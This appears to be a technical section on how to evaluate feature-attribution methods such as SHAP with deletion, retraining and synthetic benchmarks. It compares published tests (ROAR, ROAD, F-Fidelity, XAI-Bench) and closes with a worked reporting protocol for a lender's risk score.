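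Adding an independent feature shows the effect on a ranking. Let f = 2x₁ + x₃, where all three features are standard normal and x₂ is still a copy of x₁. For the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal SHAP values are 2, 0 and 1, and the conditional ones are 1, 1 and 1. The table gives the average prediction in two deletion tests, then the average R² of models retrained after each step. (The retraining columns apply one ranking to the whole dataset.)

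| Ranking | Removed features drawn from background (lower is better) | Removed features filled in from the rest (lower is better) | Retrained after removing the top features (lower is better) | Retrained on the top features only (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ (marginal SHAP) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
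| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The marginal SHAP ranking scores best when removed features are replaced with background values, but ties for worst when they are filled in from the remaining features or when the model is retrained without them. It also does well when a new model is trained on only the top features, because x₁ and x₃ together contain all the information the model needs. But only the background test distinguishes it from the last ranking, which puts the unused copy first.

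An auditor who wants to know which field the model uses needs a test that distinguishes x₁ from its copy. A biologist looking for informative genes has no reason to prefer one to the other, so a test that treats them alike is appropriate. No single removal rule is neutral between marginal and conditional SHAP, because each rule is the value function of one of them.

### Several removal values and the combined score

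Since the removal value can decide which explanation scores best, one correction is to repeat the test with several values. This helps if the evaluator reports each result separately, but averaging the results reintroduces the problem. For a linear model, averaging the deletion scores from several removal values gives exactly the score of a single test that uses the average of those values.

In the earlier example f = x₁ + x₂ at (3, 2), the SHAP rankings from backgrounds A = (0, 0) and B = (2.5, 0) each won when their own background supplied the removal values. Averaged over both tests, B's ranking wins with a score of 3.08 against 3.17 (lower is better). If the evaluator adds another removal value identical to A, A's ranking wins with 2.89 against 2.94. A ranking is sure to win regardless of such choices only if it wins with every removal value the evaluator considers reasonable.

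The combined score from Blücher and colleagues is a ranking's insertion score minus its deletion score. In the earlier model f = 10·x₁·x₂ + 6·x₃, where the insertion and deletion tests disagreed, the SHAP order has a combined score of 0.5, and the order that beat it on deletion has a combined score of 0.

The combined score also has a closed form if the test's value function has no interactions among three or more features. With the features numbered in ranked order, it equals

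( (d − 1) × φ₁ + (d − 3) × φ₂ + … − (d − 1) × φ_d ) / (d + 1)

where each φ is a Shapley value computed with the test's own removal rule. The weights fall steadily from first place to last, so no ranking can beat the ranking by these Shapley values. The earlier guarantee for linear models therefore extends to models with pairwise interactions. In the example with the copy, the marginal SHAP ranking gets the highest combined score, 1, when removed features come from the background. When they are filled in from the rest, every ranking scores exactly 0.

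The combined score is therefore a good way to check whether software ranks features correctly for a stated value function, but it can't show which value function to use. It also still depends on the removal value, as Picard and colleagues found when they tried more removal values.

### A removal value made for the model

A network may respond to a grey patch that looks empty to a person, so Picard and colleagues compute a separate image for each network to supply the replacement pixels. An optimizer adjusts the image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, which leaves only that layer's constant terms to produce the output. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimizer fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and changes only how the frequencies line up. The same image is used for every photograph, so it can't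 restore evidence that a particular photograph contained.

In their tests, this image balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than existing removal values did. However, the measures they used for these two properties overlap with the optimizer's goal. They measured information by the size of the network's outputs, which shrink when the last layer receives zeros. They measured closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, and an image with zero activations can't be very far away if some training image has small activations. Neither measure shows that the new removal value leads to more accurate rankings of explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that the optimizer may not find the best image.

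Boosted trees have no such last layer. The nearest equivalent for tabular data would be a row for which the model outputs its average prediction, but many rows can qualify. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ has an average of 0, both (0, 0) and (2.5, −2.5) qualify. At the input (3, 2), replacing x₁ alone with its value from the first row lowers the prediction by 3, and replacing x₂ alone lowers it by 2. With the second row, the drops are 0.5 and 4.5, so the best ranking of the two features reverses.

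### Filling in removed features from the data

The position of a constant removal value can also reveal the outcome. Suppose an explanation method ranks income first for every accepted applicant and age first for every refused one. If the evaluator replaces the top feature with a constant, a retrained model can predict who was accepted from which column contains the constant.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces this leak for images with ROAD (Remove and Debias), which interpolates each missing pixel from the surrounding ones and adds noise. A network trained to spot the replaced pixels did much worse than when they were filled with a fixed value. In a comparison of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, different test procedures agreed more often with ROAD. Results with and without retraining were similar enough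 that the paper dropped the retraining step.

ROAD doesn't transfer directly to tables. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that its interpolation relies on properties of images, and the columns of a table have no natural neighbours. The tabular equivalent is to estimate the missing features from the known ones, as Aas and colleagues did for conditional SHAP. If the explanation and the test use the same estimator, they share its errors, so the test can't detect them. Even with a perfect estimator, the test would penalize the marginal SHAP ranking in the example with the copy.

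### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining as a way to separate lost information from unfamiliar inputs. Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), has three steps:

1. Explain every training and test image, and replace a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
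2. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
3. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence of a better explanation.

They repeated the training five times for each method and percentage, because retrained networks differ slightly.

Most of the accuracy lost in an ordinary deletion test can come from the network never having learned to handle altered images. On ImageNet, replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. In the test with retraining, the basic attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, were no better than random rankings.

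But the 63.53% measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The same ambiguity affects the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues use to check ROAR. Only four of its 16 features are related to the label, and a deliberately bad ranking removes the other 12 first. The original linear model quickly loses accuracy, which the researchers count as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. Under ROAR, however, accuracy holds until the informative features are removed.

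However, all 16 features share a noise term about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 supposedly uninformative features to cancel that noise, which makes them suppressor variables and gives the original model good reason to rely on them. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. The deletion test may therefore correctly identify the features the original model relies on, while ROAR correctly identifies those that carry information about the label.

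Hooker and colleagues also warn that when features are copies of one another, accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They recommend testing several percentages and looking for a sudden drop. More usefully, they recommend that before retraining a model that selects features, we mask any input it is known to ignore. If we mask x₂ throughout the example with the copy, the average R² for the marginal SHAP ranking falls from 0.70 to 0.30, the best result of the four rankings. This works for a tree model that never splits on x₂, but not for one that occasionally does.

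Another reason ROAR underrates good explanations is that negative attributions can be informative. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out that ranking from the highest attribution to the lowest puts features with negative attributions last. Such a feature may be evidence for a different class and still help a retrained network recognize the correct one. Ranking by absolute value prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundant features.

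They prefer to keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, as in the last column of the table. On three small image datasets, all three attribution methods they tested did worse than random under ROAR when 90% of the pixels were removed. When they kept only the top 10%, Integrated Gradients consistently did best. They also save computation by fine-tuning only the network's last layer, which they say is 100 times faster than full retraining when the fine-tuning uses a tenth of the data and training rounds. Freezing the other layers makes it harder for the network to start using features it had ignored, but linear models and boosted trees have no earlier layers to freeze.

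Cai and colleagues take the success of Integrated Gradients as a sign that their test works, because theory predicts that this method should perform best. But Integrated Gradients measures attributions from the same reference value that the test uses for removed pixels, so its success could partly come from this shared assumption. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did well with ResNet50 but hardly better than random with Swin, a transformer.

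One possible cause is that effects cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Exact SHAP values are also zero here, so replacing Integrated Gradients with SHAP wouldn't help.

The smoothness of an explanation can also affect its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to the blurriness of attribution maps. Blurring a map requires no access to the network, so it can't add information about how the network works. If blurring improves the score, that isn't evidence that the map has become more faithful.

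### Training with random gaps

A model can instead learn to handle missing features before anyone explains it. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs masked at random, so the masks contain no information about the explanation being evaluated. The paper tested its scores on image, time-series and text data, using explanations damaged by known amounts. The scores ranked these explanations by damage more accurately than existing methods did. Like the similar test by Selbæk and Hammer, this doesn't show whether a score can detect proxy credit.

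*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to RoBERTa, a language model, by masking words during fine-tuning. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test supported the claim that masked texts had become normal inputs for the model. If the developer deploys this fine-tuned model, the explanation and the test both describe the model in use, which answers Hase and colleagues' objection that retraining shifts the question to a different model.

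Training on randomly incomplete inputs solves the off-manifold problem by moving the test towards conditional SHAP, so the test still isn't neutral. A flexible model trained this way with squared error approaches a conditional expectation, like the regressions that estimate conditional SHAP. In the example with the copy, the model would learn to use x₂ whenever x₁ is missing.

### Benchmarks with known distributions

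Missing features can be filled in exactly only if their distribution is known, as it can be with artificial data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library that generates features from distributions such as the multivariate normal and lets users set their correlation. It computes five scores, including agreement with exact Shapley values. The scores use the conditional value function by default, but users can select the marginal one.

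The researchers also imitated a real dataset of wine-quality ratings by generating normally distributed features with the same covariances. The table gives some of their results for a decision tree (higher is better in every column). SHAPR uses the conditional methods from Aas and colleagues, and MAPLE, like LIME, fits local linear models.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | Retraining score | Correlation with exact Shapley values |
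|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| SHAPR | 0.528 | 0.549 | 0.945 |
| LIME | 0.368 | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| MAPLE | 0.034 | 0.818 | 0.685 |
| Random values | −0.007 | 0.698 | 0.004 |

SHAPR agrees best with the exact Shapley values but scores below random values on the retraining test. MAPLE scores highest on the retraining test but only slightly above random values on faithfulness correlation. An evaluator who used only one of these scores could recommend either method, depending on the score. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining may give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated.

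XAI-Bench makes it easy to vary the correlation between features while keeping the rest of the design fixed. As correlation rose, the methods' faithfulness scores generally fell, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations got worse, because the test removes one feature at a time and fills in its value from the others. When features are nearly copies of each other, the filled-in value is almost right and the prediction hardly changes, so even exact marginal SHAP values can agree less with the test as correlation rises.

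The artificial wine data may be less similar to the real data than the reported measurement suggests. The researchers measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The average over the features was 0.20, which they call a good fit. But this measure compares each column separately, so it can't show whether the artificial columns depend on one another as the real ones do, beyond the covariances the researchers copied. They acknowledge that there is almost certainly a gap between artificial and real data. XAI-Bench is best for finding conditions in which a method fails, and a good score doesn't establish that the method will work on a particular real dataset.

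### A refitting check for dependence

Before choosing a test, an analyst would like to know whether dependence between features matters for the model at hand. Selbæk and Hammer propose rebuilding the model's predictions from its partial dependence curves, with and without fitted coefficients, and comparing the results on held-out rows:

relative gain = ( R² with fitted coefficients − R² without ) / R² without

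When features are independent, fitting can improve these curves only through sampling noise, so a clear gain is a sign of dependence. This was tested on artificial data with eight features and a known correlation between every pair. The table gives the gain in per cent.

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
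| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

The gain must be calibrated for each type of model. For a random forest, even a gain of 0.9% is well above the negative values found with independent features. The size of the gain also can't be compared across models, since a correlation of 0.85 gave a gain of 59% for the neural network and 3.9% for the random forest. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that the difference arises because neural networks extrapolate more wildly to off-manifold inputs, while a forest's predictions stay within the range of values it has learned.

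Correlation can still cause problems when the gain is near zero. Partial dependence curves reproduce any additive model exactly, whatever the correlation, so fitting coefficients can't improve them. The gain would therefore be zero for f = 2x₁ + x₃, where an exact copy reversed the result of the deletion test. It would also be zero for the earlier example f = x₁·x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, because no coefficient can change its flat curves. A large gain is a useful warning, but a small gain doesn't show that the features are independent.

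Selbæk and Hammer say that at correlations typical of real tables, leaving the coefficients unfitted lowers R² by only 1% to 2%. But the loss seems larger in their own results on the 13 real datasets, where fitting raised the average R² for partial dependence by about 15%. A few datasets may account for much of that increase, and dependence between features may not be the only cause.

### A protocol and a worked report

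These corrections work better together than alone, as long as the evaluator chooses the question before looking at the scores. The table separates the steps researchers have tested from advice that follows from the arguments above. None of the studies tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the question and who is asking it | Reasoned advice |
| Fix the value function and main background to suit the question | Reasoned advice, supported by the proofs that a matching test favours its own assumptions |
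| Score each SHAP background with each removal value | Tested on images, reasoned advice for tables |
| Include shuffled explanations, and reject any score that prefers them to intact ones | Tested on 13 tabular datasets |
| Run the refitting check and calibrate it for the model type | Tested on artificial data |
| Average results within each dataset, then compare across datasets | Standard statistical practice |
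| Report the full grid and every change in ranking | Reasoned advice, supported by the tests in which rankings changed |

Treating each dataset as a single observation prevents an evaluator from counting the same evidence many times. Selbæk and Hammer used 20 splits and four model types per dataset, but the splits share most of their training rows and the models share all of the data. The variation between splits suggested that SHAP's average R² was precise to within ±0.004. Averaging the results for each dataset leaves only 13 values for the comparison with partial dependence. SHAP's lead of 0.096 then had a p-value of 0.019, which is good evidence but much less certain than it would seem if the thousands of results were counted separately.

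To illustrate the protocol, suppose a lender uses a linear risk score and refuses an applicant who scores 20. Replacing each feature with its average over all applicants lowers the score by 6 for recent accounts, 3 for income and 1 for debt. With averages over accepted applicants, the drops are 7, 4 and 5. These drops are also the SHAP values for the two backgrounds. The table gives the average score during deletion (lower is better).

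| Explanation | Removal values from all applicants | Removal values from accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all applicants (accounts, income, debt) | 13.75 | 11.50 |
| SHAP, accepted applicants (accounts, debt, income) | 14.25 | 11.25 |
| Shuffled SHAP values, average | 15.00 | 12.00 |

A difference found for one applicant may not hold in general. Suppose the lender also has five loan datasets with boosted-tree models. For these models, an explanation isn't guaranteed to score better just because its background matches the test's removal values. Using accepted applicants as both the background and the source of removal values improves the average deletion score by 0.25, 0.05, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.10 points compared with the other background. The mean is 0.12, with a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.32. The lender's report could then contain these entries.

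| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the model refuse this applicant and not the accepted ones? |
| Value function and background | Marginal, with accepted applicants as the background, both chosen before testing |
| Refitting check | Not informative for the linear model, because its gain is always zero |
| Control | Both explanations beat shuffled SHAP values with both sets of removal values |
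| Ranking changes | Recent accounts stays first, income and debt change places, and each explanation wins with its own removal values |
| Replication | Five datasets, mean improvement 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32) |
| Decision | Use the comparison with accepted applicants because it answers the question, and make no claim that it is more faithful |
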